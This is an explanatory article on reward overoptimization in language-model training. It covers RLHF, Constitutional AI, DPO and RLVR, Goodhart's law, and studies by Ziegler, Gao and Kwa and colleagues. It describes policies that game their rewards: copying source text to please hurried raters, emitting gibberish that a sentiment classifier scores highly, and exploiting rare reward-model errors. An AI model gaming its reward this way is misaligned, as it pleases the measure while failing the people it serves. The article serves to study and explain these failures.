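# Reward overoptimization on subjective feedback in RLHF, Constitutional AI, DPO and RLVR

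## What do RLHF, Constitutional AI, DPO and RLVR optimize?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not a good assistant, since the text contains bad answers as well as good ones. Developers therefore train the model further. Much of this training consists of scoring the model's responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Four common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Constitutional AI, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They differ mainly in where the score comes from.

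The score stands in for the quality of the response, which is harder to measure. Raising the score usually improves the responses at first, but past some point the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

In all four methods, the policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the true reward is the quality the designers want, which they can only estimate.

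### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Suppose the prompt is "summarize this post". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied RLHF to this task at OpenAI, using posts from the website Reddit. In one post a nervous young man is about to cycle to the beach on a first date and would like some tips. RLHF turns such a post into a reward in three steps:

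1. Several versions of the model write summaries. A hired rater reads the post and two of the summaries, and picks the better one.
2. The developers train a second network, the reward model, on many such choices. It takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number, which should be higher for the summary that raters would prefer.
3. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward the summaries that scored well.

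The developers can then collect comparisons of the new summaries and go round again.

Raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers, so the second step needs a rule connecting the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73: raters should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Here that is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

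The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every summary's score would not change the predictions, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. The comparisons are also relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. For example, both summaries of the beach post might leave out the beach, and the rater would still have to pick one.

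### The common objective

Reinforcement learning on the reward alone would push the policy toward whatever scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the policy maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It can be estimated by sampling many responses from the trained policy and averaging the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the trained policy wrote only summaries from a set that made up a tenth of the reference policy's output, and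 kept their relative frequencies, the divergence would be the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are more trustworthy. But the penalty does not measure quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially.

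The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference policy. The policy that would maximize the objective exactly takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Suppose two summaries start out equally likely and one scores a single point higher. With β at 1, the higher-scoring summary ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. A low β thus lets a small difference in score almost entirely determine which summary the policy produces, even if that difference is only a mistake in the reward model.

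### Other sources for the reward

The method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), developed at Anthropic, keeps most of this process but replaces some of the human raters with a language model. In the original version, humans still compared responses for helpfulness, so the beach post would have gone to them. The language model compared responses for harmlessness. If the post instead explained how to read a girlfriend's messages without her knowledge, the model might compare a summary that repeats the instructions with one that describes the post but leaves them out and explains why.

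A feedback model receives the prompt, both summaries and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model assigns a probability to each option, such as 0.8 to the second summary, and these probabilities become the label. The developers combine these labels with the human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model (called a preference model in Anthropic's early papers) on both, and run reinforcement learning as before. An earlier stage, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, prepares the policy but does not provide a reward.

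DPO trains the policy directly on the same kind of comparisons, made by a person or a model, without a separate reward model. For the beach post, training raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived this procedure by taking the formula that gives the best policy for a reward and solving it for the reward. The reward a policy implies for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference policy's, up to a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO fits a reward to the comparisons as RLHF does, with the policy itself serving as the reward model. The policy writes no new summaries during training.

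RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on an open family of language models, introduced the name. Its training kept the rest of the objective above, including the KL penalty. A response earned 10 points if it passed the program's check and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics, the program compared the response's final answer with the known one. For instruction following, it checked whether the response obeyed a constraint in the prompt.

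RLVR can't score "Summarize this post" because the task has no known answer. If the prompt is "Summarize this post in fewer than forty words," a program can check the word count. But thirty words about the weather would then earn the same 10 points as a faithful summary, and only the KL penalty would keep the policy on topic. RLVR suits tasks in which the check covers most of what people want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits RLVR with eliminating the subjectivity of RLHF, which is true for tasks of that kind, but a word count leaves the subjective part of a summary unscored. Developers can also have a language model grade open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria, but this brings judgment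 back into the reward.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The problem with rewarding a stand-in for the real goal is older than machine learning. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Later writers restated this as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a car dealer pays staff by the number of cars sold, they may sell cars at a loss, and the number of sales is then no longer a good guide to the health of the business.

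Overoptimization is Goodhart's law applied to a training reward. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimizing a learned proxy so far that the true objective suffers. Performance on the true objective can improve before it declines, and those gains are why developers use these methods. The decline is hard to detect in practice because the proxy reward, the one number that is easy to monitor during training, doesn't show when it begins.

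Overfitting is a different problem, although the two look alike. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the same textbook, draws the contrast: in overfitting the training examples are too narrow, while in overoptimization the training signal itself parts company with the goal. The difference shows up on posts that the policy has never seen. An overfitted summarizer would score poorly there, by the same measure that it was trained on. An overoptimized one could score very well, because its habits please the reward model on any post, while human readers liked its summaries less. Fresh data is enough to expose overfitting. Exposing overoptimization takes a second opinion on quality. (Gao and colleagues note that one can still file overfitting under Goodhart's law, as the special case in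 which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.)

Reward hacking is a broader term than overoptimization. It covers any behaviour that gains proxy reward in a way the designers didn't want, whether the reward is learned or written by hand. It can occur without overoptimization, which begins when further gains in proxy reward lower overall quality. For example, a policy might learn to pad its summaries because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores, yet still improve overall because it is also learning to get the facts right.

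### Two kinds of error

A proxy reward can go wrong at two points. One is specification error, the difference between what the designers want and what the raters, principles or rubric reward. For example, suppose a restaurant owner wants customers to eat well and pays the cooks according to diners' ratings. Diners give high marks to salt and butter and feel the effects later. The ratings accurately reflect what diners liked, but that isn't quite what the owner wanted to pay for.

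Now suppose the owner gets tired of collecting ratings. An assistant studies last year's and learns to estimate, from a photograph of each plate, what diners would have given it. Last year the best cook happened to garnish with parsley, so the assistant marks parsley up, and soon there is parsley on everything. No diner would have given those marks. This is modelling error: the difference between what the raters or rubric would reward and what the reward model or judge scores. (A judge, here, is a language model prompted to score or compare responses.)

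Gao and colleagues also distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, as when raters choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the second mismatch more bluntly in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they say reward models learn human approval, which is not the same as human benefit. The two mismatches need different remedies. More comparisons from the same raters can reduce modelling error, as more ratings would have taught the assistant that parsley counts for little, but they don't fix the second mismatch, which the butter illustrates.

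RLHF and DPO are both subject to specification error and modelling error, though in DPO the modelling error is in the policy itself. In Constitutional AI, the principles may specify the wrong behaviour, the feedback model may misapply them, and the reward model may mispredict the feedback model's choices. RLVR with a program has no learned scorer, so any gap between the reward and the intended behaviour is specification error, because training rewards whatever the program accepts.

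### What "subjective" means

Here, a criterion is subjective if competent judges who understand the task can still disagree about it and no outside check can settle the matter. For example, two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary of the beach post should mention that its author is nervous, and they have nothing to check their answers against. The total of a column of figures isn't subjective, even if two bookkeepers get different answers, because a recount will show which of them is wrong.

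Stiennon and colleagues called summarization "a subjective task". The researchers had set the standard themselves, and they picked the same summary 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement was presumably carelessness, but neither the agreement rate nor the Bradley-Terry formula can separate carelessness from real differences of opinion. If 60 of 100 raters prefer summary A, the formula puts A ahead by about 0.4 points, whether all 100 were wavering or 60 firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred the other summary. Casper and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise because it lets the majority's taste become the reward.

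The criteria for judging a single task usually differ in how subjective they are. A program can count the words in a summary, and a patient reader can check whether each statement in it appears in the post. People are more likely to disagree about whether the summary covers the important points, and even more likely to disagree about whether it reads well. Mathematics is similar, since a program can compare the final number with the known answer, but the clarity of the explanation is a more subjective judgment.

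The choice of algorithm also does not determine how subjective a reward is. Lambert describes preference data that developers build automatically from mathematics problems by pairing a correct answer, as the preferred response, with an incorrect one. DPO on these pairs learns from answers that have been checked for correctness, even though it is a preference method. In reinforcement learning, the reward is still subjective when a judge scores responses with a rubric, even if the developers call it verifiable.

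## What happens when raters reward something other than what was wanted?

A policy can learn exactly what its raters reward and still disappoint the people who built it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first clear case of this in language models. One of the tasks was to summarize Reddit posts. The hired raters thought the trained model's summaries were better than the ones people had written, but the researchers disagreed.

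### The experiment

The policy started as GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The researchers trained it separately on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a "positive and happy" style and the other in a "vividly descriptive" style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four summaries of a post at a time and picked the best. Raters have to read the post however many summaries they compare, so showing four makes better use of that effort than showing two. The reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options. The probability that raters pick a summary is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, raters should pick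 the first summary about 53 times in 100.

The researchers then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. They subtracted a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, from the reward, which they had scaled so that the scores of the original GPT-2's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. β was 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. At 0.03, the policy could drift 10 nats from the original GPT-2 with a penalty of only 0.3 points.

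In the style tasks, raters preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model on the scores of a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Raters preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77% of the time. The model trained on classifier scores sometimes wrote like a reviewer. In one story, a character says, "I love this. I love this whole room."

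Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce these style results from OpenAI's published code. The summarization results are harder to repeat because the code leaves out the system that collected new comparisons while the policy was training.

### A policy that copied

For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons. They instructed raters to choose summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the original text. The instructions contained nothing about copying.

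One of the Reddit posts opens by explaining that it was going to be a YouTube comment. The writer, a musician, then says that the singer Emma Blackery's music is deeply moving and they have no idea why, that it is hard to take for more than a few songs because it brings on tears, and that they are jealous of her ability. The trained policy's summary skips the opening line and copies the next four sentences almost word for word. It is accurate but stops before the tears and the jealousy. Another version of GPT-2, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, produced "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why," which merges the musician's jealousy with the separate statement about not knowing why the music is moving.

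The policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It was somewhat selective about where it copied from. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries opened with the first three words of the post, but this fell to 0.2% when the post began with a word such as "hello" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". They added that the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so they could not show that the reward model had learned more than to reward copying.

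Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset for statements that the original did not support. The table shows their counts and the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the original. Both come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work.

| Model | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, news |
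|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 91.7% | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 96.9% | 8 of 30 | 83.6% | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 94.0% | 11 of 30 | 69.6% | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback alone | 29.0% | 26 of 30 | 2.5% | 29 of 30 |

A sentence copied whole from a post usually stays true. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or joining parts of sentences that didn't belong together.

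The researchers then had raters compare the models on 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three raters voting on each text. The raters preferred the policy trained on human feedback alone to the human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying, since a small model was unlikely to summarize that much better than people. The raters also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policy's summaries, which won only 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news.

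ROUGE is an automatic measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. The policy scored lower on ROUGE than the model that had only learned to imitate human summaries, although raters preferred the policy 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. ROUGE is a rough guide to quality, but the disagreement was a reason to look at what the policy was writing.

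### Why raters chose the copies

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any training on feedback, and those summaries were accurate. Raters were told to penalize inaccuracy, so they chose those summaries, and training made copying more common. If this is the whole explanation, the raters followed their instructions, but the researchers had left something out of them.

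But it doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The second explanation is that raters took a shortcut. They could check whether a summary's sentences appeared in the post much faster than they could judge whether a paraphrase was faithful. A rater in a hurry could follow the rule OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers inferred this from the raters' choices. They also blamed their own process, because they typically wanted labels back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to catch careless work before the reward model trained on it.

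However, some of the human-written summaries were poor, which weakens the case that raters were taking a shortcut. The full summary of the Emma Blackery post is "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a careful rater could reasonably prefer four copied sentences to that.

Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their raters much more closely, but these raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers looked at the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which raters had favoured the opening sentences by a wide margin. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers decided that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

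The same closely trained raters rated simple copying poorly on Reddit, so the evidence for a shortcut in 2019 is stronger there. The comparison is still inexact, because Stiennon and colleagues had first removed the shortest human-written summaries, which tended to be bad.

### Disagreement, and why averaging doesn't cure it

The raters of 2019 often disagreed with one another and with the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues estimated how often two people would pick the same output out of four, where chance alone would give 25%:

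| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the appendix that describes the measurement. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, which appears to be a mistake.

Even two researchers chose different summaries nearly four times in ten. On Reddit posts, raters agreed more often with each other than with the researchers. This is only weak evidence that the raters shared a standard that the researchers didn't, since the figures for researchers are uncertain by 5 points either way. The test also used outputs from the original GPT-2, which seldom copied whole sentences, so it could show little about how raters would treat copies. Scale's quality checks used test questions with outputs from the same model,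 so a rater could pass them without often having to choose between a copy and a good paraphrase.

Ziegler and colleagues did not think that collecting several labels for each comparison and averaging them would resolve the difficulty. A rater may be able to tell whether a summary is accurate, repeats itself and covers the main points. But when each of the four summaries has a different flaw, the rater has to decide which flaw matters most. Honest raters find it hard to do this consistently, and their inconsistency makes careless raters harder to spot. The researchers suggested asking for something less ambiguous, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary, or a correction. Two raters who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

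Averaging also can't remove a habit that most raters share. If seven in ten raters pick whichever summary copies from the source text, a vote among a hundred will favour the copy more reliably than a single rater would. The comparisons with human-written summaries already used a majority vote of three raters, and the copies won easily. Averaging helps more when raters judge by what the researchers wanted. Among the closely trained raters of 2020, the most common choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

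Better-trained raters may also have reduced the copying itself. Stiennon and colleagues measured what share of each summary's pairs of adjacent words appeared in the same order in the post. For their larger policy the figure was 46%, slightly below the 49% of the model it started from, while their smaller policy copied slightly more than its starting model. But the raters can't have been the only reason for the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues started from such a model in 2019, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news after training on human feedback.

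### Two other failures

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without a KL penalty, with reward from the Amazon review classifier rather than human raters. The policy continued every passage with strings such as "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated these continuations 99.97% positive on average. The output was still gibberish when they added a bonus for variety.

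No reader asked to pick a happy continuation would choose that one. Judged by what people would call happy, this is a modelling error, because the classifier had learned from real reviews and its scores meant little on text so unlike them. A KL penalty works well here because the original GPT-2 would almost never write such a string. It helps much less against copying, since copied sentences are ordinary English and GPT-2 already produced some of them.

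The other failure came from a bug introduced while the researchers were reorganizing their code. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters liked least. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the output stayed fluent. The instructions for the happiness task told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when given an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a run, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can.

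The raters correctly marked the explicit text down, and the reward model learned to do the same, but a sign error made the code optimize for the lowest score instead of the highest. This was therefore neither a specification error nor a modelling error. Correcting the sign fixes the problem completely, whereas the copying policy came from code that worked as intended.

### Which error the copying was

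The copying was a specification error. Raters chose the policy's summaries over human-written ones by a large margin, on texts that the policy had not trained on. If the reward model had seriously misjudged their preferences, they would have rejected those summaries. The reward model was still imperfect, since the raters liked the first three sentences of the source text even better. But a more accurate model of these raters would probably have led to more copying.

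The researchers suggested that the instructions should have discouraged copying or that the raters were cutting corners. In either case, the raters' choices differed from what the researchers wanted, and the policy learned from those choices. The same raters could not have exposed the problem, because a policy trained to please them will tend to do well when they judge it. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

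It is less clear whether this was overoptimization. Training improved the policy's accuracy, which was far higher than that of the GPT-2 it started from. The researchers regularly judged outputs themselves during the project, but the paper includes none of those judgments except the accuracy counts, so readers can't tell whether the summaries had been better earlier in training.

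## How does quality change as optimization continues, and why does it fall?

Finding out when a policy's responses stop improving requires measuring their quality at many points during training, and each measurement takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true quality, so they could measure any response at any stage of training.

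### An experiment without raters

The stand-in for the raters, which the researchers called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate human-written responses. The experiment had three steps:

1. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one that it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set aside 10% of them for testing.
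2. They trained proxy reward models on the remaining comparisons. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
3. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and one point was one standard deviation.

The researchers optimized with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues had used, and with best-of-n, which samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They ran PPO mostly without a KL penalty. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, but a larger n still means more optimization because there are more responses to choose from.

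### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Logarithms here are natural. The formula follows from giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that the proxy scores it above 90% of the starting policy's responses. The starting policy's ranks are spread evenly. Best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of rank u by n × u^(n−1), because any of the n samples can win and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

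Best-of-2 is therefore 0.19 nats from the starting policy, best-of-100 is 3.6 and best-of-1,000 is 5.9. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper limit on how far the policy moves from where it started. Suppose a policy answers only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and the reward favours "yes". With a large n it will almost always answer "yes", so it moves at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually the case for long answers.

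Measuring best-of-n doesn't require new samples for every n. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how to draw one large pool of responses and average over every possible subset of size n. Gao and colleagues used this method to trace the whole curve.

### The two curves

The gold score rose at first and then fell, with both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gold score. The researchers found that these formulas fit the results:

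best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets the size of the early gains, and b sets how quickly they shrink. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so values of b can't be compared between the two formulas. The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fit well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because it makes the curve infinitely steep there.

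The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), and the gold score there is a²/(4b). Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 (invented values). The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 nat | 1 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4 nats | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 nats | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 nats | 4 | 0 |

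Six samples are enough to get about three quarters of the possible gain in quality. Going from 147 samples to 22,000 loses a quarter of the possible gain, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b − b × log d. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its value there is b × d. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gold score there is 1.36.

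The gold score falls more gradually with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. At four times the peak's KL divergence, where d has doubled, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of zero whatever the coefficients, while the reinforcement learning formula still gives 61% of its peak score.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula also predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line didn't fit well enough to predict it.

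KL divergence isn't a good way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, and much further before quality began to decline. One reason is that best-of-n only picks among responses the starting policy already writes, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence, but the true objective might begin to fall with fewer.

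The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to get the same early gains, but it reached a higher peak. (DPO shows a similar rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model.)

### What changes the peak

As the number of parameters in the proxy grew, *b* shrank smoothly for both methods, so the peak was higher and the decline was slower. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for every proxy size, so all of the improvement came from the smaller *b*.

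More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training again on the same comparisons made little difference. A reward model that guesses has an average penalty of 0.693 per comparison. Averaged over proxies of different sizes, training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the penalty to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

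A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both policies. The researchers had expected the larger policy to find the proxy's mistakes sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

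More surprisingly, the KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent overoptimization, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It made the policy settle closer to where it started, but at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The proxy score was higher with the penalty at the same divergence, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

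### Why ordinary noise can't explain the fall

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't make quality fall, though it does affect which responses are selected. The proxy sometimes scores a response too high by accident, and picking the highest score tends to pick those responses.

Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an error Z, where the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected quality of a response with proxy score s is then

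E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

E is the average and Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The last fraction is the share of a gain in proxy score that reflects a real gain in quality. If quality and error have equal variance, the share is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average is about 2 points better in quality. If the error has only a quarter of the variance of quality, the share is 80%.

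The share is always above zero, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. This kind of noise makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make quality fall. In the experiment the gold score did fall, so the errors must have been of another kind.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Of the four kinds of failure they classify, it is the only one that no imperfect measure can avoid. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest person available probably isn't the best player. The paper considers regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to deal with, because one can discount high scores by the right amount. The discount makes the estimate of quality more accurate, but it doesn't change which response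 scores highest.

Gao and colleagues suggested that regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the beginning. If so, regressional Goodhart would affect a, and b would have another cause.

### Rare but enormous errors

The argument above assumes a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that adds between ten and several thousand points to its proxy score but is unrelated to its quality. Best-of-100 has only a 1% chance of including such a response, so it nearly always returns a good one. Best-of-100,000 will include about ten and return the one with the largest error. That response is only average in quality, so all of the gain disappears.

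*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. The effect is weak when the errors are normally distributed, but if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest-scoring options.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty may not protect against such errors. If the reference policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

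A policy can raise its average score a lot with little KL divergence by behaving like the reference policy nearly all the time and occasionally writing a response with an extremely high score. Suppose the chance that the reference policy's response scores above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy could behave exactly like the reference policy 99% of the time and write one of these responses the other 1%. That would raise its average score by more than 10 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2. If it instead wrote a response scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, it could still gain 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would take at least 50 nats.

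Such a policy is almost identical to the reference policy, so its responses are on average no better, despite the huge proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They proved that these policies exist, but not that training would find one, and they thought it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow.

They also proved that if the errors have light tails and don't depend on quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the quality of the best policy grow without limit.

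To see which case applied in practice, they examined two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret.

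The researchers then searched for the text that Starling would score highest. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would be a very poor way to exploit the reward, because the policy would be more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points.

There was no sign of the heavy tails that catastrophic Goodhart requires, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and OpenAI's reward models may have been different. If those models also had light-tailed errors, the fall that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the errors probably depended on quality.

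Optimization can leave responses worse than they were at the start, which is another reason to think the reward model overrates bad responses in particular. If its errors were independent of quality, luck would favour good and bad responses equally, so a better response would always have at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. Best-of-n could then never do worse on average than a single random sample, however heavy the errors' tails. But the fitted curves eventually drop below the starting point, and the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from the Amazon review classifier was far worse than what GPT-2 wrote before training.

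A reward model's errors can do damage even if they cancel out on average, when they depend on the quality of the response. Suppose the model scores excellent and terrible responses perfectly but is erratic on middling ones, rating them too high as often as too low. The highest scores will then go to middling responses that happened to get a large positive error, so selecting for ever higher scores will never lead to the excellent ones.

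### When the policy leaves familiar ground

Gao and colleagues thought the fall was mainly due to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. A proxy may track quality well on ordinary responses but stop tracking it on extreme ones. Suppose that in the comparisons of beach-post summaries, raters usually preferred 40 words to 20 because the longer summary had room for the nervousness and the first date. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is usually true of the summaries in its training data. The policy then writes 400 words. The reward model gives this summary a very high score, but it is longer than anyone wants to read. OpenAI's researchers had seen policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

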